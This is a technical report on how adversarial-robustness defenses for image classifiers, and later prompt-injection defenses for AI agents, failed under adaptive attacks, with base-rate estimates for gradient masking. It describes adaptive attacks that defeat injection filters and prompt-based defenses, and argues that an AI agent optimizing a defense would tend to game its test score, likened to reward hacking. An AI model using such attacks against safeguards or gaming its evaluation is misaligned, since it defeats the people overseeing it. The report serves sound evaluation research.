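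They considered attacking a larger set but dismissed this as "computationally impossible" and said the attack might not converge. Their attack failed on the other combinations because it was optimized only for the few in the fixed set. EOT can draw a few new combinations at each step, so an attacker doesn't need to cover all 12,528 at once. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network in all ten of ten runs.

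PixelDefend replaces each image with a nearby one that has higher probability under a generative model. The PixelDefend paper similarly ruled out an attack on the whole system, on the grounds that the gradients vanish over the long computation and the attack would take too much compute. BPDA avoids both problems.

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" tested five ways of processing an image, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. Its white-box attacks failed, and it attributed this to the attacker's lack of access to the random choices made at test time. An attacker using EOT needs to know only the distribution of those choices.

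"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" went further and included an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for being detected to its loss. The attack never succeeded, even with no limit on how far it could change an image. Failure without such a limit is one of the five warning signs of masking. LID depends on an image's nearest neighbors, which change as the attack changes the image. The gradient accounts only for the current neighbors, so it soon points the wrong way.

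These papers all treated the difficulty of running a gradient attack as evidence that the network was robust. With stochastic activation pruning, the difficulty may have gone unnoticed, but Xie and colleagues and "PixelDefend" both described it and did not investigate further.

The claims for two defenses held up, and neither defense obfuscates gradients. Adversarial training's 47% accuracy under attack is close to what Mądry and colleagues had measured. Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made against a first one. Na and colleagues had run a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same perturbation limit, so the cascade version is a weak defense even though its claim held up.

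### Thirteen defenses with better tests (2020)

After these results, researchers tested their defenses more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose authors ran adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in the 2017 survey to one third in the 2018 survey and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defenses were robust, they attacked thirteen of them and broke them all.

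"Nearly all" may be a slight overstatement for this sample. According to the case studies, three of the thirteen papers, on a sparse Fourier transform, a new training loss and an ensemble of low-precision networks, had no explicit adaptive evaluation. That leaves about ten defenses whose creators tried to design an attack against them and found none that worked.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses from those accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. They picked defenses that clearly illustrated some idea, and took only one when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, so the thirteen are not a random sample. They reported every defense they initially selected, so they didn't drop any that resisted. They also sent their results to all the defenses' authors, who confirmed them for twelve of the papers.

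#### k-Winners-Take-All

In an ordinary network, each neuron passes on its output if it is positive. In k-Winners-Take-All, only the k largest outputs in a layer pass, and the rest become zero. With the setting that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a layer of 1,000 neurons passes on 100 values. A tiny change to the image can push one neuron out of the top 100 and another in, and these swaps spread through the later layers, causing the abrupt changes in the loss. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction, it jumped several times within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range.

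The defense's designers intended this, so they knew that white-box gradient attacks would work poorly. As an independent check, they used transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. They called this the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks trained from different random starting points can differ a lot internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A false claim of 50% accuracy can therefore survive a transfer attack. The designers had not tried attacks that query the defended network and use only its outputs. They also ran their gradient attacks for just 20 to 40 steps, with no repeats.

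Running PGD for 400 steps didn't help much. Averaging over 20,000 points worked because Tramèr and colleagues spread them over distances comparable to the full limit of 8 brightness levels. At that scale, the jumps average out and the overall slope appears. Over 100 steps, this takes two million gradient computations per image. The same attack reduced the accuracy under attack of a version with ordinary training from 13.1% to 0%. The adversarially trained version kept only 0.16%, so the defense had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives, presumably because the attack used during training failed in the same way as the attacks in the test.

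#### Asymmetrical adversarial training

This defense has sound gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to resist their attacks. It trains ten detectors, one for each class. The "cat" detector learns to accept images of cats and reject images of anything else, even if an attacker has altered those other images. In one version, an ordinary classifier first names a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image.

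The paper that introduced the defense tested it with a two-stage adaptive attack. The first stage changes the image until the classifier predicts a wrong class. The second raises the score of whichever wrong-class detector is currently highest. Suppose the image shows a dog and the classifier now labels it "cat". If the "truck" detector has the highest score, the attack uses the rest of its permitted change to make the image look more like a truck. The defense only checks the "cat" detector, which still rejects the image, so the attack can fail even when it maximizes its loss perfectly.

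Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a loss that has a fixed target class. If the target is "cat", the attack first makes the classifier output "cat" and then raises the "cat" detector's score. They repeated the attack for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

In a second version of the defense, the detectors classify the image themselves, and the class with the highest score is chosen. The original attack on this version also raised the highest wrong-class score, but it didn't require that score to exceed the correct class's score, so both could rise together. The targeted attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. The defense's training objective was similarly imperfect, because it trained the detectors for the wrong classes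 to reject altered images but didn't train the correct class's detector to stay confident on them.

Adding more steps and restarts to the attack lowered accuracy by only about one more point, and Tramèr and colleagues doubt that it will fall much further. So this defense has some robustness, but much less than its authors claimed.

#### Ensemble diversity

The ensemble-diversity defense trains several networks together and rewards them for assigning different probabilities to the incorrect classes, so that one change to an image is less likely to fool them all. Nothing in it should damage the gradients. Its developers tested it against many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01.

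Three of those attacks were variants of PGD, so they were likely to fail together. Each ran for ten steps of one tenth of the limit. Ten such steps are just enough to get from the original image to the limit, but an attack that starts at a random point may need to travel up to twice as far and so run out of steps. This probably explains the paper's odd result that the attack starting from the original image did better than the one starting from a random point.

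Tramèr and colleagues started from the defense's original evaluation code and at first changed only the attack's settings. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from the claimed 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. For the remaining images, they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered it to 0%.

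### What caused the thirteen failures

Tramèr and colleagues list the attack ideas that each defense illustrates, but they don't assign each failure a cause. The causes in the next table are this report's interpretation of their case studies, and another reader could reasonably assign several defenses different causes. "Main cause" means the main reason the original tests gave too high a figure. An attack on the wrong component leaves out part of the defense or focuses on a part that doesn't decide the result. A dash means the case study gives no comparable claimed figure.

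| Defense | Claimed | Remaining | Main cause | Masked gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Masked gradients | Yes |
| Error-correcting codes (many classifiers spell out a code word) | 57% | under 5% | Masked gradients | Yes |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image) | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | Masked gradients | Yes |
| The Odds are Odd (checks how scores react to noise) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Poor loss | No |
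| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy (new training loss) | 24% | under 0.5% | Poor loss | Possibly |
| Temporal Dependency (checks speech transcripts for consistency) | – | all attacks undetected | Poor loss or coding error | No |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30%; 55% | 11%; 37% | Poor loss | No |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (checks noise and distance to other classes) | – | 0% | Poor loss | Possibly |
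| Generative classifiers | – | 0% on CIFAR-10 | Wrong component | Possibly |
| Sparse Fourier transform (compresses the image) | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | about 15 changed pixels are enough | Wrong component | No |
| Mixup Inference (blends in other images) | about 57% | 43.9% | Wrong component | Possibly |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps | No |
| EMPIR (mixes low- and high-precision networks) | 13.5% at limit 0.1 | 1.5% at limit 0.031 | Weak attack, reason unclear | Possibly |

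On this reading, a poor loss explains five of the thirteen failures, masked gradients explain three, an attack on the wrong component explains three, and an attack that was otherwise too weak explains two. Weak attacks used in training contributed to the failures of k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training. This fault is separate because it weakens the network itself, not just the test.

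The error-correcting codes defense masked gradients because of rounding errors in its code. The code squashed each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1, took its logarithm, normalized the result again and took a second logarithm, and the rounding errors in this chain ruined the gradients. The paper's plot of accuracy against the size of the permitted change was a suitable check for masking, but the paper wrongly cited the falling curve as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. Accuracy was still near 40% at a limit of 0.5. It should have been no higher than about 10%, because a change that large lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform gray, and a ten-class classifier can then only guess.

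The ME-Net paper considered earlier attacks on random preprocessing and used BPDA, but it approximated the gradient with only one random set of deleted pixels per step. Averaging over 40 sets lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained version from 35% to 15%. Some of the remaining robustness seems real, since Tramèr and colleagues couldn't get the network's accuracy below 10% even after removing the preprocessing.

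Tramèr and colleagues broke the sparse Fourier defense with an existing attack. The defense compresses an image, reconstructs it and then classifies it. The original evaluation used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the compression, and compression made most of them harmless. Nobody had attacked the compression and the classifier together before, although every step of the compression has a usable gradient. Their attack targeted both and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defense.

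Mixup Inference blends the input with other images several times and averages the network's scores. The paper's adaptive attack made several adversarial changes separately and averaged them, so it was mostly averaging changes that failed. An attack that computed the gradient through the blending reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the blending.

Two of the detectors failed because of how their authors combined several goals in one loss. The Odds are Odd rejects images whose scores shift too much when it adds noise. It catches standard attacks because they produce images that are either barely misclassified, and so sensitive to noise, or misclassified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose full set of scores matched that of a normal image from another class, and the detector did not flag them.

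*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* also counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the network's answer. The paper's own attack summed four loss terms with only one adjustable weight, and probably satisfied only the strongest term. The attack that broke the defense made one image that the network confidently misclassified, then searched the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks.

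The five entries marked "possibly" are uncertain. Generative classifiers and Mixup Inference use randomness, which can hide gradients, but in both cases the attack's target seems to have mattered more. EMPIR rounds its internal numbers heavily, and its original evaluation had already used an approximate gradient to get around that. The case study doesn't establish why that attack was still so much weaker. Changing the loss was enough to break Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy, though Tramèr and colleagues compare its failure with that of k-Winners-Take-All. Turning a Weakness into a Strength has both a step count with no gradient and a badly combined loss.

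Gradient masking contributed to between three and eight of the thirteen failures, compared with seven of the nine defenses in the 2018 survey. The apparent fall may mean that authors had learned to check for the most publicized mistake, but it could also result from how the thirteen defenses were selected. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately avoided choosing several defenses that failed in the same way, so their sample could underrepresent masking if it was still common in 2020.

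Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem as "methodological rather than technical". In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques to break some defenses. By 2020 every tool needed was already in the literature, but researchers testing their own defenses often used the right tools incorrectly. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers on broken defenses were partly responsible, because they usually showed only the final successful attack and not how its designers had found it.

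### More than fifty models under one fixed suite (2020)

Croce and Hein tested far more models, but didn't design an attack for any particular one. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers at recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They used the original models if they were public or the authors sent them, and otherwise trained new ones from released code. Several authors didn't reply or couldn't provide anything. If authors with weaker results were less likely to share their work, the sample makes defenses look better than they were.

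Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. The largest drop was for a digit classifier, from 64.25% to zero. The one model whose accuracy wasn't lower scored 0.03 points above its reported figure. Its original evaluation used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

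The other 36 models, including the exception, ended within 10 points of their reported accuracy. This is a much better record than in the other three surveys, probably mainly because of the kind of defense involved. Papers that added a small improvement to adversarial training had usually reported roughly correct figures. The most robust models were of this kind, and most of them lost between 2 and 6 points. The fixed suite may also have understated some failures, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All.

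The nine randomized models did worse. All fell below their reported accuracy, seven by more than 10 points and three by more than 25. Croce and Hein's suite used EOT, a standard method for attacking randomized defenses, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. It reduced the ordinarily trained version of ME-Net to 18.2% accuracy, close to the 15% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with their custom attack. It reduced the adversarially trained version to 26.3%, lower than the custom attack's 32%, though the two teams may have tested different copies of the network.

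The individual attacks help explain why the original figures were too high. PGD with the standard loss, even with automatic step sizes, gave a lower accuracy than reported for only 21 of the 49 deterministic models. PGD with the replacement loss did so for 45. In its basic form the replacement is

> DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here z_y is the network's score for the correct class, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are its highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 20 and the next two score 12 and 10, the loss is −(20 − 12)/(20 − 10) = −0.8. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it would make the standard loss's gradient round to zero. Changing only the loss would therefore have corrected most of the reported figures at least slightly, and some by a great deal.

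One of the 49 models shows that gradient masking doesn't always lead to a false claim. For a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, nearly every entry of the standard loss's gradient was zero, and the attack using that loss left 79.67% accuracy. They had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better attack, and AutoAttack reduced the figure only to 40.22%. A survey of masked gradients would therefore include this network even though its claim wasn't broken.

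This was the largest independent evaluation at the time, and others continued it. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, RobustBench covered more than 120 models. The counts from the four papers can't simply be added, because Croce and Hein also tested k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and the adversarially trained network from the 2018 survey. They also often tested several models from the same paper.

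## Turning the record into a base rate

A base rate is the share of past cases in which something happened, used as a starting estimate for a new case before anyone examines its details. If 3 of the last 10 bridges of one design cracked within twenty years, about 30% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, and an inspection can then raise or lower it. For a defense that scores high but that nobody has yet attacked adaptively, the past cases are earlier defenses that people other than their builders re-tested.

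Those cases support two rates. The break rate is the share of defenses whose claimed robustness falls substantially under an adaptive attack, and the masking rate is the share whose apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. The two rates are equal in the ICLR 2018 survey, because the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients are also the seven whose claims failed. They differ in 2020, when all thirteen defenses failed but only three clearly masked their gradients and another five possibly did.

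Only the masking rate measures how often hidden gradients explain a high score. The break rate covers every reason the score might be wrong, including an attack with a poor loss or too few steps. If a loop returned 100 high-scoring defenses that resembled the thirteen from 2020, nearly all would lose much of their score to a good attacker, but masking would explain the loss in only 23 to 62 of them.

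### From a count to a probability

The obvious estimate from 7 of 9 is 78%. The same method gives 100% for 13 of 13, which would mean that no later defense of that kind could survive, and thirteen cases can't justify that conclusion. The usual remedy is to start with a prior, a judgment of how likely each possible rate is before seeing the counts. A uniform prior treats every rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

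If the true rate is p, the chance that seven particular defenses mask their gradients and the other two don't is p⁷(1 − p)². That is 0.0084 for a rate of 0.8 and 0.0020 for a rate of 0.5, so after the count a rate of 0.8 is about four times as probable as a rate of 0.5. Averaging over all rates with these weights gives the probability that the next defense masks its gradients:

> ∫ p · p⁷(1 − p)² dp ÷ ∫ p⁷(1 − p)² dp = 8/11 ≈ 73%, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

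For k cases out of n, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if there had been one extra case of each kind. The break rate from 13 of 13 is therefore 14/15, or 93%. An informed attacker could also evade all ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017. Including them brings the pooled count to 7 + 13 + 10 = 30 of 32, which gives 31/34, or 91%. The counts can be pooled because no defense appears in more than one of these three surveys.

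The choice of prior matters little. The Jeffreys prior, which is also common, adds half a case of each kind instead of a whole one and gives 75% for 7 of 9 and 96% for 13 of 13.

The small number of cases matters much more. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard range of rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. With p̂ = 7/9, n = 9 and z = 1.96, it is

> ( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ) = ( 0.778 + 0.213 ± 0.345 ) ÷ 1.427

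or about 45% to 94%. For the pooled 30 of 32 it is 80% to 98%.

Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent random draws from a single population. The nine defenses were every ICLR 2018 paper that met the survey's rule, so they are a sample only if we treat them as representing other defenses people might have built in the same way. They also weren't fully independent. Athalye and colleagues describe Defense-GAN's idea as nearly identical to PixelDefend's, but with a different kind of generative model. If one fails, the other is likely to fail too, so the two provide less information than two unrelated defenses would.

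### Choosing the past cases

Every new case belongs to many groups, and those groups can have different rates. A 60-year-old cyclist who smokes has one life expectancy as a cyclist and another as a smoker. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that versions of it arise under the other standard interpretations of probability as well as the one that equates probabilities with frequencies. He answers that a probability is always conditional on some description of the case, but grants that this doesn't settle which description to use when making a decision.

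A common rule is to use the narrowest group that still contains enough cases to estimate a rate. Groups of defenses become tiny after very little narrowing, and the choice of group changes the base rate far more than the choice of prior does.

| Past cases | Outcome counted | Count | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018, white-box claims without proofs | Masked | 7 of 9 | 73% |
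| The same, without the LID detector | Masked | 6 of 8 | 70% |
| The same nine plus three excluded papers | Masked | 7 of 12 | 57% |
| Thirteen from 2020, clear cases only | Masked | 3 of 13 | 27% |
| Thirteen from 2020, clear and possible cases | Masked | 8 of 13 | 60% |
| 2018 and 2020 surveys pooled | Masked | 10 to 15 of 22 | 46% to 67% |
| Thirteen from 2020 | Broken | 13 of 13 | 93% |
| 2017, 2018 and 2020 surveys pooled | Broken | 30 of 32 | 91% |
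| Croce and Hein's models | Lost over 10 points | 20 of 58 | 35% |

Counting the three excluded ICLR papers as unbroken and unmasked would lower the 2018 rate from 73% to 57%. But two of them contain proofs, which hold whether or not an attack can find a useful gradient, so masking can't inflate their results. The third made no white-box claim to test. A classifier whose only evidence is a high score under white-box attacks is unlike any of these three, so 7 of 9 is a better match for it than 7 of 12.

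The LID detector is harder to classify. The LID paper didn't propose it as a defense, which is one reason to drop it and use 6 of 8. Whether to count it as masked is also debatable. Masked gradients explain why the paper's own adaptive attack failed, but an attack that ignored the detector was enough to defeat it. If it counts as broken but not masked, the masking count for the survey is 6 of 9, which gives 64%.

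The kind of defense makes a larger difference. In 2018, the two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The other seven added a step between the image and the answer, such as an encoding, a random transformation or a generative model, and all seven masked their gradients. Treating those seven as a separate group raises the probability to 8/9, or 89%. The 2020 cases show a similar but weaker pattern. The three clear cases of masking all changed how the network computes its answer, while ensemble diversity and asymmetrical adversarial training, which relied on new training objectives, had sound gradients. The starting probability should therefore be above 73% for a new defense that rounds, randomizes or reconstructs its input, and well below 73% for one that only modifies adversarial training, although two cases from 2018 are far too few to say how far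 below.

The last row of the table shows how much the break rate depends on the same distinction. Of the 58 models that Croce and Hein tested, 20 (13 deterministic and 7 randomized) lost more than 10 points of robust accuracy, and most of the others were modest variations on adversarial training. The 35% is probably somewhat too low, because it comes from a fixed suite of attacks. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a 91% break rate for defenses in general, though 91% fits defenses that claim a new mechanism.

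The break rate also depends on the definition of "broken". Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to show that the original tests had been too weak, not to drive accuracy to zero, though they report that most of the thirteen defenses gave no benefit over an undefended or baseline model. A stricter rule might require accuracy under attack to fall below 10%, or an equivalent collapse for detectors and other defenses measured differently. Six of the nine defenses from 2018 and ten of the thirteen from 2020 would count as broken under this rule. The exceptions from 2020 are ME-Net, Mixup Inference and asymmetrical adversarial training. Across the two surveys, the break rate is 88% under the looser rule and 71% under the stricter one.

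The 2018 survey is the closest match for an image classifier with a new component, a high score and no proof, and its 73% masking rate is a defensible starting point. The 2020 survey supports a lower rate. It may be a better guide to builders who take some care to avoid masking, because its defenses came from researchers who knew about the 2018 results and had mostly tried adaptive attacks themselves. Pooling the two surveys gives a masking rate between 46% and 67%. This range excludes the ten detectors because Carlini and Wagner didn't sort the detectors' failures by cause.

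### Selection effects

Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses by hand, and their stated reasons show that they included strong-looking defenses as well as weak-looking ones. They chose k-Winners-Take-All because it destroys gradients on purpose, so the count includes one case of gradient masking that was certain from the start. They chose The Odds are Odd because it relied on what they saw as a common misconception, that the peculiarities of standard attacks can reveal every adversarial example. Other choices should have favored the defenses. They expected Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy to be a strong candidate, and ME-Net's developers had tested it thoroughly. They also chose asymmetrical adversarial training, whose authors, they write, "seemed to have done everything right".

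The papers reported every defense they selected, so the break rate avoids the most serious form of cherry-picking, in which attackers publish only their successes.

Their rule of taking only one defense per idea causes a different problem, mainly for the masking rate. Suppose 20 papers shared one trick that masks gradients, and 5 others each had a separate idea with sound gradients. Taking one paper per idea would produce one masked defense out of six, although 20 of the 25 papers masked their gradients. The 2020 counts therefore give shares of ideas, not papers, and correcting for this would require knowing how many papers used each idea.

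All three surveys drew mostly on published work, which had already been filtered because reviewers are unlikely to accept a defense with a poor score. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas. Ten work and reach 50% accuracy under attack, twenty mask their gradients and only appear to reach 50%, and seventy score badly. If conferences accept only the thirty high scorers, two-thirds of the accepted defenses mask their gradients, compared with one-fifth of all the ideas.

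This filter makes gradient masking look more common among defense ideas than it is. But a defense that has already earned a high score has been through a similar filter, so the base rate from published papers should apply to the winner of a search, not to every candidate the search tried.

Some defenses also go untested. A break rate based on attack papers in general would be too high, because attackers may prefer well-known targets or ones with obvious flaws, and a failed attack makes a less interesting paper. The ICLR 2018 survey largely avoids this problem because it covered every paper that met its selection rule and reported both the seven broken claims and the two unbroken ones. The true break rate would still be higher than 7 of 9 if either unbroken defense has an undiscovered weakness.

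Rebuilding defenses may also have introduced errors, since a poor reconstruction could make a defense look weaker than it was. Only four of the nine ICLR papers had released complete source code when Athalye and colleagues wrote. For PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues had to substitute a related generative model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available. The risk is greater for the exact accuracy figures than for the finding that defenses masked gradients, because a long generative loop or a random pruning step hides gradients in any faithful reconstruction. The risk mostly disappears in 2020, when the code for all thirteen defenses was public or available on request.

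### Re-tests since 2020

Later tests of individual image defenses, such as parametric noise injection in 2022 and the two compression defenses in 2025, found both masking and robustness that looks mostly real. Researchers picked these cases to make a point about testing, so the cases show that masking persisted after 2020 but don't give a new base rate.

Larger counts come from language models, where the attacker writes text. *The Attacker Moves Second* covers twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which plants an attacker's instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks broke all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

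The defenses that failed were of four kinds. Two defenses that use carefully worded prompts let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON, which relies on a check that the attacker supposedly can't see, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time against one who did.

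With a uniform prior, 12 breaks out of 12 defenses give an estimated break rate of 13/14, or 93%, the same as for the thirteen image defenses of 2020. The defenses were also chosen in a similar way, to cover a wide range of techniques. The paper lists other areas in which later work undermined published defenses, including methods for making a model forget training data and for hiding whether a given record was in that data. Because the list includes only failures, it shows that the problem occurs in many areas but not how often.

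*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites adaptive attacks that succeeded 50% of the time against eight prompt-injection defenses. That average can't go into a count of broken defenses, because it could mean that all eight stopped half the attacks or that four stopped every attack and four stopped none.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, included a kind of defense that the earlier study had left out, and some of the ten defenses they tested held. They had a language model write new injections over six rounds, telling it only how often each earlier attempt had worked and not which defense was in place. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. "Tasks completed" is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finished when nobody was attacking it.

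| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Wording of the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Wording of the prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
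| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Three of the ten defenses did badly against the fixed attack, so an adaptive attack had little apparent robustness left to remove. Of the seven that looked good at first, the three filters got much worse, while the four defenses that limit the agent's actions kept their failure rates below 8%. Counting the three filters as broken gives an estimated break rate of 44% with a uniform prior. If DRIFT also counts as broken because its failure rate more than doubled, the estimate is 56%.

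The defenses that held don't depend on recognizing an attack. Progent works out from the user's request which actions the agent may take and blocks the rest. CaMeL and ROPE check where the details of an action came from, so an account number planted in an email can't become the destination of a payment, however the email is worded. Like the defenses in the two ICLR papers with proofs, these protect by restricting what can happen, not by relying on the failure of known attacks. A break rate based on filters and prompts is therefore weak evidence about them, just as a masking rate based on unproven image defenses is weak evidence about the proven ones.

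Their success has limits. CaMeL blocked every attack on this agent, but the agent finished only 26.3% of its tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defense. Progent reduced task completion only slightly here. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, however, both models that Ma and colleagues tested with Progent finished fewer than 7%, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 12.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness on that second set when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, but four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

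The attacker was also fairly weak. Against PIGuard, six rounds of attack with almost no feedback succeeded 28.0% of the time. The attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* used the filter's confidence scores as a guide and succeeded 71% of the time, though against a different model. Ma and colleagues note that they optimized their attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, which probably understates what an attacker could achieve. The four defenses have survived one adaptive test, but it was less demanding than the tests the twelve earlier defenses faced.

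Four defenses appear in both studies, so together the two cover eighteen. Fourteen of them failed, if we count Reminder, which barely resisted the fixed attack, as broken and DRIFT as unbroken. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one broken and one unbroken defense to the count, gives a break rate of 15/20, or 75%. This is lower than the 93% from the earlier study alone only because the pool now includes defenses that limit actions, so the reference class problem arises in this field too.

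The later re-tests don't add to the count of masked defenses. Most of the successful attacks on language models used search, reinforcement learning or human ingenuity, which don't need the defended model's gradients, and *The Attacker Moves Second* describes gradient attacks on text as still unreliable. A text defense could hide its gradients completely and still gain little protection against these attacks. The re-tests support a high break rate for defenses whose builders tested them against fixed attacks, but the masking rate still comes only from the 22 image and speech defenses from 2018 and 2020.

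## Reasons an AI agent would hide gradients more often than human authors

The masking rates from 2018 and 2020 describe defenses that people built. An agent's rate would be higher if its way of searching favored masked gradients more strongly than human research did. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Masked solutions are easier to find than robust ones.
2. The loop keeps whatever scores highest.
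3. The score comes from attacks that masking defeats.
4. Nothing in the loop removes masked candidates.

None of these premises requires the agent to intend to fool the test. If all four hold, the winning defense is far more likely to hide its gradients than the average candidate.

### Ordinary training already finds masked networks

Adversarial training with a weak attack can mask gradients even when no AI agent is involved. The usual weak attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single PGD step that starts at the original image and moves every pixel value by the full limit. FGSM finds the most damaging permitted change if the loss is linear across the permitted range. It needs one gradient, while PGD needs seven or more, so training with FGSM takes much less compute.

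Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a flexible network can do well in this kind of training in two very different ways. It can classify every permitted version of an image correctly, which is the intended result. Or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless change, although damaging ones exist:

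> L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ_FGSM is the change that FGSM makes. Training measures only the left side, which is close to zero in both cases. The weights determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and how strong the attack is, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

The same paper tested this on Inception v3, a large photo classifier that an earlier team had trained against a one-step attack similar to FGSM. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients had become misleading but hadn't vanished. Their average length was 0.17,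 compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

The trained network misclassified 26.6% of attack images made with its own gradients and 36.3% of those made on a different, undefended network. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among the five warning signs of gradient masking. The trained network's attack images were also weak against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of images made on the ordinary Inception v3. So besides learning to resist the attack's images, the network had made the attack produce weaker ones. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, although here the only optimizer was ordinary gradient descent.

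The change can be sudden. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described networks that were fairly robust until their accuracy under PGD fell to zero within a couple of passes through the training data. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Small changes to the training attack determined whether it happened. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels.

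| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8 levels from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 levels from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 levels from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

An agent tuning the step size could easily go from 10 levels to 16. Clean accuracy would give no warning, because it went up.

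*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. If FGSM provides the score, the network therefore scores 43 points higher once its gradients are masked than it did before.

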